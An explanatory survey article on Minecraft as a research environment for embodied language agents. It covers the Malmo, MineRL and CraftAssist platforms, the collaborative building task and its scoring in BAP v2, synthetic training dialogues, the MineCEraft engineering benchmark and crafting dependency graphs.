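# Minecraft as a testbed for embodied language agents: what its simplicity buys and what it leaves out

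## The game, the agents and why researchers chose it

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up blocks and build with them. The Swedish company Mojang released the full version in 2011, Microsoft bought the company in 2014, and the game has sold more than 425 million copies. Since the mid-2010s, artificial intelligence researchers have used it as a testbed, an environment for studying or comparing agents under controlled conditions. Many of these agents are now embodied language agents, which control a body in a physical or simulated world and can use language with partners. They are built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce language from large amounts of text. In Minecraft, the body is an ordinary player character. The game world is far simpler than a kitchen or a building site, which makes some questions about language and cooperation easier to study but leaves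 others out.

### The game

A Minecraft world is a voxel grid, meaning 3D space divided into equal cubes that each hold one material. Most cubes hold air, and the rest hold one of a few hundred block types, such as dirt, stone, oak wood, glass or water. A player can break a block and place it somewhere else, and most blocks stay put even with nothing beneath them, so a roof stays up after its walls are removed. Only players and mobs, the game's creatures, can stand between grid positions. Each block counts as one metre across, and the game updates 20 times a second. A generator lays out mountains, forests and caves from a random number called the seed, so researchers can create a map that no agent has seen by changing the seed.

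In creative mode, a player has unlimited blocks of every kind, can fly and cannot be harmed. In survival mode, the player has to gather materials, eat, and fight or avoid hostile mobs. Most useful things come from crafting, which means combining items according to a fixed recipe. For example, three blocks of wood and three of wool make a bed. Many items are prerequisites for others. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, mining iron ore requires a stone one, and mining diamond requires an iron one. Researchers often call this dependency order the technology tree. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) counted 371 items in the game's hierarchy and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover it.

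People often play Minecraft together on a shared server, where they see each other's buildings and talk by typed chat. The server holds the world and sends each player's program the part around that player, and the program sends back the player's actions. Any program that sends the right network messages can therefore join as a player. *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) added an assistant bot this way, without changing the server, and people gave it orders in the ordinary chat window.

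### Three levels of control

An agent can control its character through the screen and keyboard, through a programming library, or through ready-made tools, and these differ in how much digging a single command does. At the lowest level, the agent receives images and returns key presses and mouse movements. MineRL, a software package for such experiments, supplies a colour image of 640 by 360 pixels in most of its environments, and its *General Information* lists the actions an agent can send back. The command `{"attack": 1, "camera": [10, 45]}` presses the attack button and turns the view by 10 degrees vertically and 45 horizontally. It lasts one step, and the agent usually has to keep attacking, with a steady aim, for many steps before a block breaks. One level up, Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library, lets a program read the game's state and control a player without a screen or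 keyboard. Its command `bot.dig(block)` turns the character towards a block and digs until the block breaks. At the top level, the agent has tools that each run many small actions. Gray and colleagues gave their bot `Dig(Location, Size)`, which clears a rectangular hole.

The levels also differ in what the agent knows. A picture shows only what the character is facing. Mineflayer uses the loaded state, the part of the world that the server has sent to the player's program, which includes blocks hidden behind rock. According to the library's project page, PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, it can find any block in milliseconds. The bot of Gray and colleagues has similar access to the block map around it. They note that a human player does not, and they advise researchers not to use this function when comparing a bot's senses and movements with a person's. Even the bot's forward view is easier to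 interpret than a picture. Where a person sees something brown, the bot receives the distance and the number 17, which means oak wood. Two agents that both "mined iron in Minecraft" may therefore have solved quite different problems, and researchers have since measured how much the tools alone contribute.

### From Malmo to language models

Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues at Microsoft turned Minecraft into a research platform, described in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (2016). They chose the game for its complex 3D worlds and endlessly varied play, which suited their aim of agents that learn to solve many different tasks. Most work on Malmo used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In 2017 Microsoft added the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge, built around a small cooperative game. *A Comprehensive Review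 of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) lists the challenge among efforts to advance learning by several agents at once.

Guss and colleagues objected that much of this early work used toy tasks, with movement in two dimensions, discrete positions or small closed maps. They contributed a dataset of more than 500 hours of human play, which yields over 60 million pairs of a game state and the player's action. A series of competitions followed in which teams trained agents to obtain a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the first round drew more than 540 submissions and that no agent obtained a diamond, though the best team reached the second-to-last prerequisite.

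*MineDojo* (2022) increased the scale, offering more than 3,000 tasks, along with 740,000 YouTube videos, 7,000 wiki pages and 350,000 Reddit posts from which agents could learn about the game. Voyager and mindcraft are a different kind of agent, in which a large language model chooses what to do and the Mineflayer library runs the actions. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) presented mindcraft as a research platform and added MineCollab, a set of tasks that several such agents have to complete together.

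For most of this history, researchers recommended Minecraft because it was hard. *MineStudio* (2024), a paper on a software package for training agents, still makes that case, saying that the game's tasks are longer and more varied than those in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes.

### The argument from simplicity

A group at Facebook AI Research had meanwhile recommended the game for nearly the opposite reason. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (Szlam, Gray and colleagues, 2019) starts from commercial voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which handle thousands of small tasks but are proprietary, have very large codebases, and can annoy customers when an experiment fails. The group wanted an open equivalent, a bot that would do whatever a player asked in the chat. Existing work on Malmo was little help because it used language sparingly, and the 2017 challenge had included neither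 language nor human partners.

Szlam and colleagues reasoned that once somebody has specified a Minecraft task exactly, carrying it out is routine programming. The grid gives every block an address of three whole numbers, so a wall or a tower is a set of addresses. The physics is simple enough that the program never has to work out whether a tower will topple, and the block types, mobs and recipes are few enough for a programmer to list in full. A walk to a distant place may take hundreds of steps and a building thousands, which makes both hard to learn by trial and error, but a standard path-finding algorithm called A* search finds the route and a short script places the blocks. They thought that even scouting and combat could be scripted reasonably well, so the remaining difficulty is working out what the person wants.

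In one of their examples, a player asks for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top. The bot has to know what a tower and a smiley are, recognise that "15 blocks tall" gives the height, and put the smiley in the right place relative to the tower. They considered this achievable with the techniques of 2019. Then the player interrupts with "wait, stop" and asks for every other block in red. The bot must understand that "stop" does not end the job and that the new request changes the tower it is still building. If it does not know what "every other" means, it should ask, watch the player stack blocks in alternating colours, and apply the pattern elsewhere. They judged this flexibility to be beyond the technology of the time, and they saw Minecraft as a place to work on it without first having to solve vision and movement.

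The game also gives the bot and the player some common knowledge. A bot told to "build a smiley" can infer that a smiley is something made of blocks, even if it has never seen the word. It can tie "small" to a number of blocks and "close" to a number of steps. The game also had many people for a bot to talk to, with 91 million monthly players in October 2018. Some of them might enjoy teaching a bot and forgive its mistakes if they were funny.

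Szlam and colleagues expected most requests to fall on a tiny fraction of what is possible in the game. An assistant that handled the common tasks would then be useful even if it failed at the unusual ones, and it could go on learning from the people who used it. In support, they observed that nobody is likely to ask for the vast majority of possible block arrangements. This is surely right, but it shows only that real requests are rare among possible ones, not that they fall into a few kinds that a team of programmers could cover. The commands that Gray and colleagues collected from crowd workers are one place to check whether they do. In any case, a high success rate on common requests would be little evidence that an assistant could handle requests like the interrupted tower, which made the problem interesting to begin with.

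Szlam and colleagues considered it legitimate in their own programme to give an agent the simulator's internal data and hand-written routines, including path-finding, building scripts, libraries of shapes and rules of thumb for words like "left" and "big". Researchers who build agents for simulated worlds often regard this as cheating, because they think the agent should learn these things. Szlam and colleagues expected this objection, but thought that learning to see and move from raw pixels would distract from the problem of language. They accepted that scripts alone would not bring real progress, and that critics might be right that an agent has to build its understanding from the ground up.

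Gray and colleagues, who built the first bot on this plan, described its drawbacks. The bot can do only what its internal command format can express. Each new ability usually requires an addition to the format, new code and new training examples, and a mistake in an early component passes into the later ones. They also acknowledged that a researcher may care more about a learning method that scales beyond today's tasks than about a bot that works on them, but noted that a scripted bot can help this researcher too by generating large amounts of training data.

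### A test of learning or a tool for studying language

How to settle the dispute about cheating depends on what the environment is for. A researcher can use it as a test and measure how well the agent copes with the world, or use it to make a language problem tractable and remove as much of the world's difficulty as possible. Szlam and colleagues drew this distinction themselves and placed their programme firmly in the second category.

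The 2021 diamond competition used both kinds of rule, in separate tracks. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a research track that prohibited hand-written behaviour. The organisers even scrambled the observations and actions so that no human could read them, and they limited training to eight million steps. In the introductory track, teams could use any technique short of modifying the game. Agents earned points for each new item on the way to the diamond, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. A run that made a stone pickaxe but never found iron would score 99.

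| Track | Best average score over 100 runs | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Research (no hand-written behaviour) | 76.97 | none |
| Introductory (any technique) | 645.55 | in 21 of 100 runs |

Part of this gap comes from training. The introductory winner trained on some 2.5 billion frames of play, hundreds of times the research limit, so the two scores do not isolate the effect of domain knowledge. The team X3 offers a better comparison, because it won the research track and also entered the introductory track with an agent that its members had scripted almost entirely. That agent scored 442.38, made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that scripts help so much because, to make a wooden pickaxe, a player must craft a table, put it down, look at it and then choose the right action, once in the whole run. A learning agent rarely finds that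 sequence by chance, but a programmer can write the crafting decision as a single if-then statement.

X3's agent was scripted except for chopping trees, which it learned. Kanervisto and colleagues report that learning works better for this task because finding a tree and walking up to it is not easy to program. This seems to contradict Szlam and colleagues, who consider such tasks simple, but the two groups used different interfaces. Competitors had a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what the character was carrying, while the scripts in the Facebook programme read the block map directly and so could look up the nearest tree. The ease of execution that the 2019 argument relies on therefore comes partly from the game's simplicity and partly from privileged access to its state. An agent that plays from the screen benefits only from the game's simplicity.

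A result from the second kind of environment can be valid and still be weak evidence of how an agent would act in an unfamiliar world. Gray and colleagues, for example, trace the command "go to the blue house" through their bot. A trained language component uses only the text to produce a structured record of a "move" command towards an object with the name "house" and the colour "blue". The bot then searches its memory for an object with those labels. The memory contains such objects because one rule treats any connected group of blocks that does not occur in nature as a single object, and another assigns it the colour of its most common blocks. The name "house" may come from a player who earlier told the bot what the object was. Finally, A* search plans the route, and the bot can remove blocks in its way and put them back.

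The experiment tests the language component, which has done its job if the bot arrives. It does not show whether the bot could recognise an unlabelled house, search for one beyond the loaded part of the world, or open the front door. A robot on a real street would need to do all of these before its understanding of the sentence was useful. Szlam and colleagues acknowledged that basic actions cannot be scripted so easily in the real world, or even in other games. Agents in the research track were given no requests, so when one never reached iron, we can't judge from that how well it would have understood a request.

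### Three things that might transfer

In *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019), the Facebook AI team still hoped that lessons from the game would help lead to assistants that work with people in the real world. Whether that is plausible depends on whether a trained model, a method or a finding is supposed to transfer, meaning that it holds outside the environment that produced it. Each kind of transfer needs its own evidence.

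A trained model transfers if it works in a new setting without retraining. Gray and colleagues thought their bot might understand commands in a similar setting if they kept its language component and rewrote only the code that interprets and executes that component's output. One could test this by running the same model in the new setting and counting its errors.

A method transfers if the same design or training procedure works again after fresh training or fresh data. *droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021) is an example, from a team that included Arthur Szlam and Kavya Srinet, who had both worked on the two 2019 papers. The team ran one agent design in Minecraft, in Habitat and on a Locobot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. The division into language, memory, perception and tasks stayed the same. The language component kept the architecture of an earlier model from the Minecraft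 work, but the team extended its training data to cover such things as grasping. Perception needed much more work. In Minecraft the bot can read the type and position of each block directly from the game. On the robot, a neural network had to pick out objects in camera images, after further training on local data for 38 kinds of object, and another routine had to estimate whether a chair was new or one the robot had already seen from a different angle. The paper describes a working platform, which supports the claim that the design is portable, but it does not measure how much performance was lost in the move.

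Finalists in the research track of the diamond competition submitted only their training code, and the organisers used it to train new agents in versions of the game that the teams had not seen. This tested the training method separately from any particular trained model, though only within Minecraft.

A general finding about agents can hold elsewhere even when no model or code transfers. In an example from Kanervisto and colleagues, the winning introductory agent, with its 20 hand-picked actions, would be useless in another game. But the observation that hand-written knowledge of a game can make agents stronger also held in the NetHack Challenge, a contest in a dungeon game played with text symbols, where scripted agents outscored learning ones by a considerable margin. Agreement between two games strengthens the evidence, but one would expect scripts to do well in both because, unlike a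 robot's work in a kitchen, they have discrete actions and exact rules that a programmer can look up.

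## A grid of blocks and the language of building

Every block in Minecraft has grid coordinates, so a program can check whether an agent has understood a request to build something. The program can examine either the command the agent derives from the request or the blocks the agent places. Researchers have made datasets for both kinds of check, and the results help test the 2019 argument that the game removes most difficulties except language.

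### From a sentence to a command

*CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Srinet, Jernite and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI Research, pairs 6,693 English commands with parses, structured records that the bot can execute. Crowd workers wrote 4,532 of the commands after reading a description of the bot's abilities. They typed the other 2,161 in the chat while playing with the bot for up to ten minutes. Annotators answered multiple-choice questions about each command, and software assembled the parse from their answers. The group kept a command only if at least two of three annotators produced the same parse.

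Slightly simplified, the parse of "Make three oak wood houses to the left of the dark grey church" looks like this:

```
action: BUILD
  what to build
    name: "houses"
    block type: "oak wood"
    repeat: FOR "three"
  location
    direction: LEFT
    reference object
      name: "church"
      colour: "dark grey"
```

The entries in capitals come from a fixed list. Those in quotation marks point to words in the sentence, which a separate program interprets. It turns "three" into a number, looks for a church in the bot's memory and fetches a stored plan of a house.

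A bot can parse a request correctly without solving the hardest part of it. For "destroy the structure that is blocking the view of the landscape", the parse contains a "destroy" command, the name "structure" and the phrase "blocking the view of the landscape", stored as a label. The bot would still have to work out which structure is blocking the view, and from where. A request can also have a complete parse when it names something Minecraft doesn't have, as in "Fill the entire tub with pepsi".

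The collection also helps test Szlam and colleagues' prediction that most requests would fall within a small part of what is possible. About 14% of the commands asked for something that the format could not express, such as turning a barn into a shop or moving a rabbit into a box. The share was about the same among workers who had just read what the bot could do and players who had no prior knowledge of its abilities. The players' result is better support for the prediction, because the workers could be expected to ask for things they had just read the bot could do. However, the players' commands averaged only 3.4 words, and somebody who had used the bot for a month might ask for more. The group also removed duplicate commands, so the share of all requests outside the format could be smaller than 14%.

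The best parser of 2020 got 60.7% of test commands entirely right. It got 76.1% of game chat commands right, and 52.5% of the longer commands that workers wrote outside the game. The measure is strict because one wrong word in a label makes the whole parse wrong. In one set of 363 errors, 125 parses had the right structure and the right choices from the fixed list, and were wrong only in the words they pointed to.

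### An Architect and a Builder

People who build together usually talk as they work, and the Minecraft Collaborative Building Task, introduced by Anjali Narayan-Chen, Prashant Jayannavar and Julia Hockenmaier in 2019, makes that conversation necessary. One player, the Architect, sees a target structure and types instructions to the other, the Builder, who must copy it without seeing it. The Architect can watch the Builder work but cannot place blocks. The Builder has 20 blocks in each of six colours and works in a region 11 blocks long, 11 wide and 9 high (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, *BAP v2*, 2025). The copy counts as complete even if its position in the region or its orientation differs from the target's.

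The games make up the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which has 509 dialogues between pairs of people and covers 150 different targets. *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) counts 15,926 utterances in it. The game window did not show coordinates, so none of the players used them, and they named shapes instead. Once the Builder had correctly arranged seven orange blocks, the pair could call the shape "the 7", and the Architect could ask for "a yellow 6" behind it. Players also mixed up left and right. One Architect sent the Builder to the right side of a yellow triangle, and when the Builder asked "my right?", the Architect apologised and changed it to the left.

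On a grid, a phrase like "the bell" refers to a set of blocks, and an annotator can list them. Madge and colleagues had linguists do this for about 100 of the dialogues. In a trial on five dialogues, agreement between two experienced annotators was 0.43, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Many of their disagreements arose because they picked slightly different sets of blocks for the same phrase, since a phrase can be vague about which blocks it includes even when every block has an exact position.

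### Predicting the Builder's next blocks

A complete game between a person and a model is hard to score, because each mistake changes what the person says next. *Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020) therefore defines a smaller task, builder action prediction. The model gets the record of a real game up to a point where the human Builder acted, and must predict which blocks the Builder placed or removed before the next message.

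The building region has 11 × 9 × 11 = 1,089 cells. In each cell, a Builder can place a block in any of six colours or remove a block, which makes seven actions per cell and 1,089 × 7 = 7,623 possible actions. Most of these are impossible at any given moment. On an empty board, there is nothing to remove and the first block must go in one of the 121 ground cells, so only 121 × 6 = 726 actions remain. A turn takes about four actions on average.

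Jayannavar and colleagues compare the total with the six actions of vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows directions through realistic scenes. The comparison is a little unfair because the navigating agent has to move step by step. In the building task, walking and turning do not count as actions, since a program can bring the character within reach of any block.

Scoring first cancels every action that the Builder later undid. In one game, the Architect asks for a third step on an orange staircase. The Builder puts an orange block on top of the second step, attaches another to its side, and then removes the first block. The placement and the removal cancel out, which leaves one net action, placing an orange block at address (0, 3, 2). A model does not have to use the same temporary block as the human or place its blocks in the same order.

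A net action is correct only if the human Builder did the same thing with the same colour in the same cell. Precision is the share of the model's net actions that are correct, and recall is the share of the human's net actions that the model reproduced. The net-action F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one test item, four red blocks are already on the board and the Architect asks for a vertical three-by-three square. The human Builder needs five more blocks. The model Llama-CRAFTS starts its square one row too high and adds eight blocks, including all five that the human needed. Its precision is 5/8, its recall is 5/5 and its F1 is 0.77. Nebula, an earlier model, lays its square flat. It also adds eight blocks, but only two of them match the human's, so its precision is 2/8, its recall is 2/5 and its F1 is 0.31.

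Exact matching can also give very different scores to equally large errors. Suppose the human has built a row of four red blocks, and a model builds the same row shifted one cell along its length. Three of the four cells still match, so the F1 is 0.75. If the model instead shifts the row one cell to the side, no cells match and the F1 is 0.

A score of 0 is reasonable if the Architect asked for the row directly behind a certain block, but less so if the instruction left the place open. *Nebula* (Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher, 2024) gives the example of a tower "in a corner". The board has four corners, and a model that picks a different one from the human Builder gets no credit. The paper also describes a Builder who stops halfway to ask "there?". The record ends the turn at the question, so the reference contains only part of what the Architect wanted, and a model that finishes the instruction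 loses points.

### A cleaner test and a fairer score

For BAP v2, Jayannavar and colleagues checked all 1,616 items in the original test set by hand. They removed 418 in which the context did not determine what the Builder should do and 43 in which the Builder had made a mistake that they could not repair, leaving 1,155. In 149 of the remaining items, they replaced a wrong or unfinished structure with the correct one that followed it in the game.

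In 84 of these, the board is empty and the instruction determines the structure but not its position. For those items, the new scoring method first shifts the model's structure across the ground and rotates it in 90-degree steps to find the best match with the human's. A tower "in a corner" of an empty board would now get full credit in any corner. All other items still require an exact match.

Nebula scored an F1 of 39.2% on the old test, and a retrained copy scored 47.0% on the corrected one, so almost eight points of Nebula's apparent failure came from the test. But the cleaning also removed 418 unclear items, about a quarter of the real turns. In some of these, the Builder should have asked a question, and without them the benchmark can't test whether a model would recognize that it needs to ask.

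Jayannavar and colleagues then split the score into parts to find out what the models get wrong. The type score compares only the numbers of placements and removals, and the colour score also considers colour. The location score checks the cells and ignores colour. For the shape score, the program may move and turn the model's blocks in every item, so it measures whether they are arranged correctly relative to each other.

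| Score | Baseline of 2020 | Nebula | Llama-CRAFTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 65.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| Colour | 62.4 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Shape | 36.3 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| Location | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Overall F1 | 27.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 |

The location score is close to the overall score for every model, and Jayannavar and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning is the bottleneck. Some of the gap between the location and colour scores comes from how they are defined. A model gets full marks for colour if it places the right number of blocks of each colour anywhere, but for location it must also choose the right cells out of 1,089. The shape score is more informative, because it would be close to the colour score of 81.2 if Llama-CRAFTS mostly built correct shapes in the wrong place. It is only 62.4, so the model often gets the arrangement itself wrong.

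Llama-CRAFTS also scores much higher when the board is empty (80.3) than when it already holds blocks (49.4). On an occupied board, the Architect can ask the Builder to copy a ring in another colour or to put two blocks on "the other side" of a line, and the model first has to work out which blocks the Architect means.

### Conversations written by a program

A few hundred dialogues provide little training data, and recording people is expensive. The grid helps again, because a program can compute the right answer to a spatial instruction. Jayannavar and colleagues wrote simulators that generate both sides of the conversation. A simulator chooses the next block, places an imaginary Builder somewhere with a clear view, and calculates where the block lies from the Builder's position. If the new block is farther from a reference block sideways than front to back, the simulator writes "left"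 or "right". Otherwise it writes "in front of" or "behind". It puts the words into a sentence template and records the correct actions.

The group generated three kinds of dialogue. Some describe random structures one block at a time, with instructions like "put a yellow block behind the orange one". Others build regular shapes, such as rows and L-shapes, one or a few blocks at a time. In the rest, the Architect asks for a whole shape at once, such as a red line five blocks long running to the Builder's left. All of these are simpler than the human dialogues because they contain no interruptions and no references to chickens or flowers, and every instruction has a clear answer.

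The group trained five versions of Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on different data. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Training data and input | Human dialogues | Random blocks | Shapes, a few blocks at a time | Whole shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only (Nebula) | 47.0 | 33.3 | 49.5 | 31.9 |
| Human dialogues, with the Builder's position | 47.6 | 32.0 | 49.7 | 32.2 |
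| Human and synthetic dialogues | 47.8 | 43.8 | 75.5 | 54.9 |
| Human and synthetic dialogues, with the Builder's position | 52.5 | 82.3 | 93.4 | 84.9 |
| The same, with a list of the blocks on the board (Llama-CRAFTS) | 53.0 | 82.2 | 92.3 | 83.7 |

Nebula does worse on two of the three synthetic sets than on the human dialogues. One possible reason is that its input did not include where the Builder was standing or facing, and "left" has no definite meaning without this information. But the second row shows that adding the information alone made almost no difference. The model had apparently not learned how to use it from the human dialogues. Scores rose sharply only when the model was also trained on the synthetic dialogues.

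Jayannavar and colleagues take the poor results on simpler data as a sign that the models were not robust. Unfamiliar wording may be part of the cause. When they trained the older 2020 architecture only on dialogues about whole shapes, it scored 75.4 on new dialogues of that kind but 11.3 on dialogues that describe shapes a few blocks at a time. A model can evidently fail on easy instructions just because it has not seen their style before, so the poor results are weaker evidence of a lack of spatial skill than they first appear.

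Llama-CRAFTS scores between 82 and 92 when a program writes the instructions and 53 when people do. It can handle "behind" and "to the left of" in regularly structured sentences, but has trouble when an Architect says that something is "still diagonal from the previous squares". This fits the view that the language is the hard part, even though most of the errors look spatial.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a higher score on BAP v2. But Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so 53.0 does not establish a limit for the best current models. GPT-4, a much larger model of the time, had scored 39.0 on the old test using examples in its prompt, almost the same as Nebula.

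### What the grid leaves out

A block in Minecraft is either in the right cell or not, whereas a real brick can be two millimetres or two centimetres out of place, and someone has to decide how much counts as an error. That choice can change a result considerably. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of physical collaboration between people and AI agents, uses continuous movements and tests how well a model predicts what a partner will do. The same predictions were scored as 71% correct with a tolerance of 10% and 90% correct with a tolerance of 20%. Net-action F1 needs no tolerance. The grid also stops small errors from adding up, since every block snaps into line, so a tower of nine blocks is as straight as a tower of two.

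Minecraft also leaves out contact and weight. The Builder never has to grip a block, press it against its neighbour or cope with one that is too heavy to lift. Even a perfect score in builder action prediction would show only that a model can predict where the blocks should go, and a robot with the same ability would still have most of the physical work left to do.

Minecraft also leaves out most structural load. The third step of the orange staircase touches the second only along an edge, and in a real building it would fall. In Minecraft a block needs a neighbour when the Builder places it, but not afterwards. People used this freely in the corpus. Some Architects explained the temporary support step by step, while others just asked for "a floating yellow block" and expected the Builder to know how to make one. The synthetic dialogues also include floating blocks, so a model trained on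 both learns to build in a way that works only in the game.

The building game used in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) also has a grid, but a move fails if the agent tries to place a block with no support beneath it. Every block still has an exact position, and a program can check the result. The rule is much cruder than gravity because it doesn't account for whether the support is strong enough.

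### Putting engineering requirements back

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that grades Minecraft buildings partly as a construction engineer would. Sidhu and Hockenmaier had both worked on BAP v2, but the new benchmark has no dialogue with an Architect and does not allow floating blocks. Its 723 tasks cover 17 types, including foundations, bridges, domes and wheelchair-accessible houses. An academic in civil engineering designed the task templates, and the group varied the sizes, materials and wording to produce the full set, so many of the tasks are similar.

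The instructions can be satisfied in many ways. One, for example, asks for the concrete frame of a two-storey building, with stairs and a set height between floors. The construction task in MineCollab gives agents a blueprint with coordinates, but Lee and colleagues have no single target to compare a building with, so they check whether it meets the requirements. Some checks count blocks or measure width and height. To count rooms, a program starts outside the building, spreads through the empty cells at walking height, and counts each enclosed space it cannot reach as a room. This works well on a grid, but it would miss a room with an open doorway.

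Two further checks concern physical building. In the first, a program starts from the blocks on the ground and moves between blocks that share a face. The structure fails if any block remains unreached, as the orange step would. The second check applies to tasks where the order of work matters. The program reads the log of placements and fails an agent that, for example, put up a roof before its supporting columns.

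Lee and colleagues tested language models with the mindcraft agent. They told each model to act as a construction engineer and to assume that someone might 3D print the structure in real life. The table shows how often each of four models met each requirement, as a percentage of the tasks to which that requirement applied. To pass a task overall, a model had to meet all of the task's pass-or-fail requirements, including the order of work.

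| Requirement | Llama 4 Scout | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 28.4 | 69.0 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| Shape | 2.0 | 20.4 | 37.8 | 31.6 |
| Size | 1.9 | 39.3 | 77.0 | 52.8 |
| Connected to the ground | 51.5 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 91.7 |
| Overall | 0.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 | 38.3 |

Shape was the main weakness of the three stronger models, as expected from BAP v2. The physical requirements made less difference than the emphasis on engineering might suggest. GPT-5 mini met all the requirements for material, shape and size in 45.4% of the tasks that had any, and it passed 39.6% of all tasks once floating blocks and the order of work also counted. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 38.1% and 38.3%. These agents would have failed most of the tasks even if floating blocks had been allowed.

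Two construction engineers who had played Minecraft before passed about 90% of a 25-task subset. They are a very small comparison group, and they could see what they were building, while the models received only text. The engineers lost to the models on one task, building the largest possible one-room cabin from 56 planks. Models often found the answer, a hollow cube four blocks wide (4³ − 2³ = 56), but neither engineer did.

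The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. The standard mindcraft prompt includes an instruction to be very brief. When Lee and colleagues removed it on the 25-task subset, all four models' scores for the order of work rose by 20 to 40 percentage points, although some other scores fell. The results therefore apply to each model with a particular prompt, and stronger models have come out since.

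### How much realism this restores

The ground check detects a block that hangs in the air, but it doesn't account for weight. A stone beam fifty blocks long that sticks out from a single column would pass, because every block in it shares a face with the next. For 21 of the 723 tasks, Lee and colleagues also simulate the forces in the finished structure. They calculate the von Mises stress, a single number engineers use to judge how close a material is to giving way, and find where it is highest.

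In one of these tasks, the agent has to build a flat roof, ten blocks by ten, on exactly five columns and make it as stable as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the fifth column right beside one of the others, and the peak stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with about 60 when the columns are evenly spread. The stability score is the stress in a good reference design divided by the stress in the agent's design, capped at 1, so this roof scores about 60/140, or 0.43. The four models in the table averaged between 25% and 57% on this measure. The score only compares designs, so a low score does not mean that the roof would collapse, and it does not affect the overall pass rate.

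Another score compares the shortest possible route with the route that the agent's building order would require. Lee and colleagues noticed that agents tend to lay a floor as a simple program loop would, starting every row from the same side, whereas a human bricklayer would turn round at the end of a row and work back. For a floor of ten by ten blocks, the shortest route has 99 steps. The loop has 90 steps within the rows and another 90 for the nine returns, which gives a score of 99/180, or 0.55. The three stronger models averaged between 0.56 and 0.60 across all the tasks scored this way. The agent does not walk the route, however. To save time, Lee and colleagues let it place each block instantly with a game command, so a wasteful order lowers its score without requiring any extra movement.

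MineCEraft restores a requirement for support, and in a few tasks an estimate of load, but the blocks still snap into place and have no weight when the agent carries them. Some structures remain impossible, such as suspension bridges, which Lee and colleagues say the game's blocks cannot represent. The benchmark checks support after the agent has finished, so nothing falls down during construction. A crew on a real site would notice a missing column as soon as they tried to put the roof on, but in MineCEraft the roof stays up, and the agent can declare the building finished before it fails the check.

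## Fixed items and recipes, and what models already know of them

Minecraft has a fixed set of items and recipes, so a program can calculate what an agent needs for any goal, generate new goals and check the results without a human judge. But players have written down almost all of the recipes, and language models have learned from what they wrote, so an agent that obtains a diamond may have remembered how to do it rather than worked it out.

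### Working backwards from a diamond pickaxe

The recipes form a dependency graph, a network of items joined by arrows. An arrow from "diamond" to "diamond pickaxe" labeled 3 means the pickaxe takes three diamonds. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) define the graph this way in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* and assume it has no loops. This is nearly true, though a player can turn an iron ingot into nine nuggets and back again.

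To plan for a diamond pickaxe, a program works backwards through the recipes. For each item, it adds up how many the later steps use, divides by the number that one use of the recipe produces, and rounds up. The player needs four pickaxes (wood, stone, iron and diamond), and each takes 2 sticks, for a total of 8. The stick recipe turns 2 planks into 4 sticks, so the player uses it twice and spends 4 planks. The crafting table takes another 4 planks and the wooden pickaxe takes 3, which brings the total to 11. A log gives 4 planks, so the player needs 11/4 logs, rounded up to 3. The player also needs 11 cobblestone, 3 for the stone pickaxe and 8 for the furnace.

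| Step | Ingredients used up | What the player must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 3 logs | none | nothing |
| Make 12 planks | 3 logs | nothing |
| Make a crafting table | 4 planks | nothing |
| Make 8 sticks | 4 planks | nothing |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Mine 11 cobblestones | none | wooden pickaxe |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks | crafting table |
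| Make a furnace | 8 cobblestones | crafting table |
| Mine 3 iron ores | none | stone pickaxe |
| Smelt 3 iron ingots | 3 iron ores, fuel | furnace |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Mine 3 diamonds | none | iron pickaxe |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | crafting table |

One piece of coal is enough fuel to smelt the iron, and so is a fourth log cut into planks. The order of steps is only partly fixed, since a player can make the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe. People also tend to plan for spare materials. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave their agent a human-written plan for mining a diamond, which lists the same 11 cobblestones and 3 iron ores but 7 logs, more than twice the minimum.

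### Scores and tasks from the graph

A program can check whether an agent has succeeded by looking in its inventory. If the agent failed, the graph shows how far it got, because a player who holds an iron pickaxe has almost certainly mined stone and smelted iron, although village chests occasionally contain the pickaxe. The 2021 diamond competition awarded points along this chain, and researchers still score agents similarly. *LiveCraft* (2026) describes a recent benchmark, MineExplorer, that checks milestones along chains of prerequisites within a fixed number of steps. Milestones record only what an agent obtained, and *EviCraft* (2026) notes that they do not show whether the agent had to search for it.

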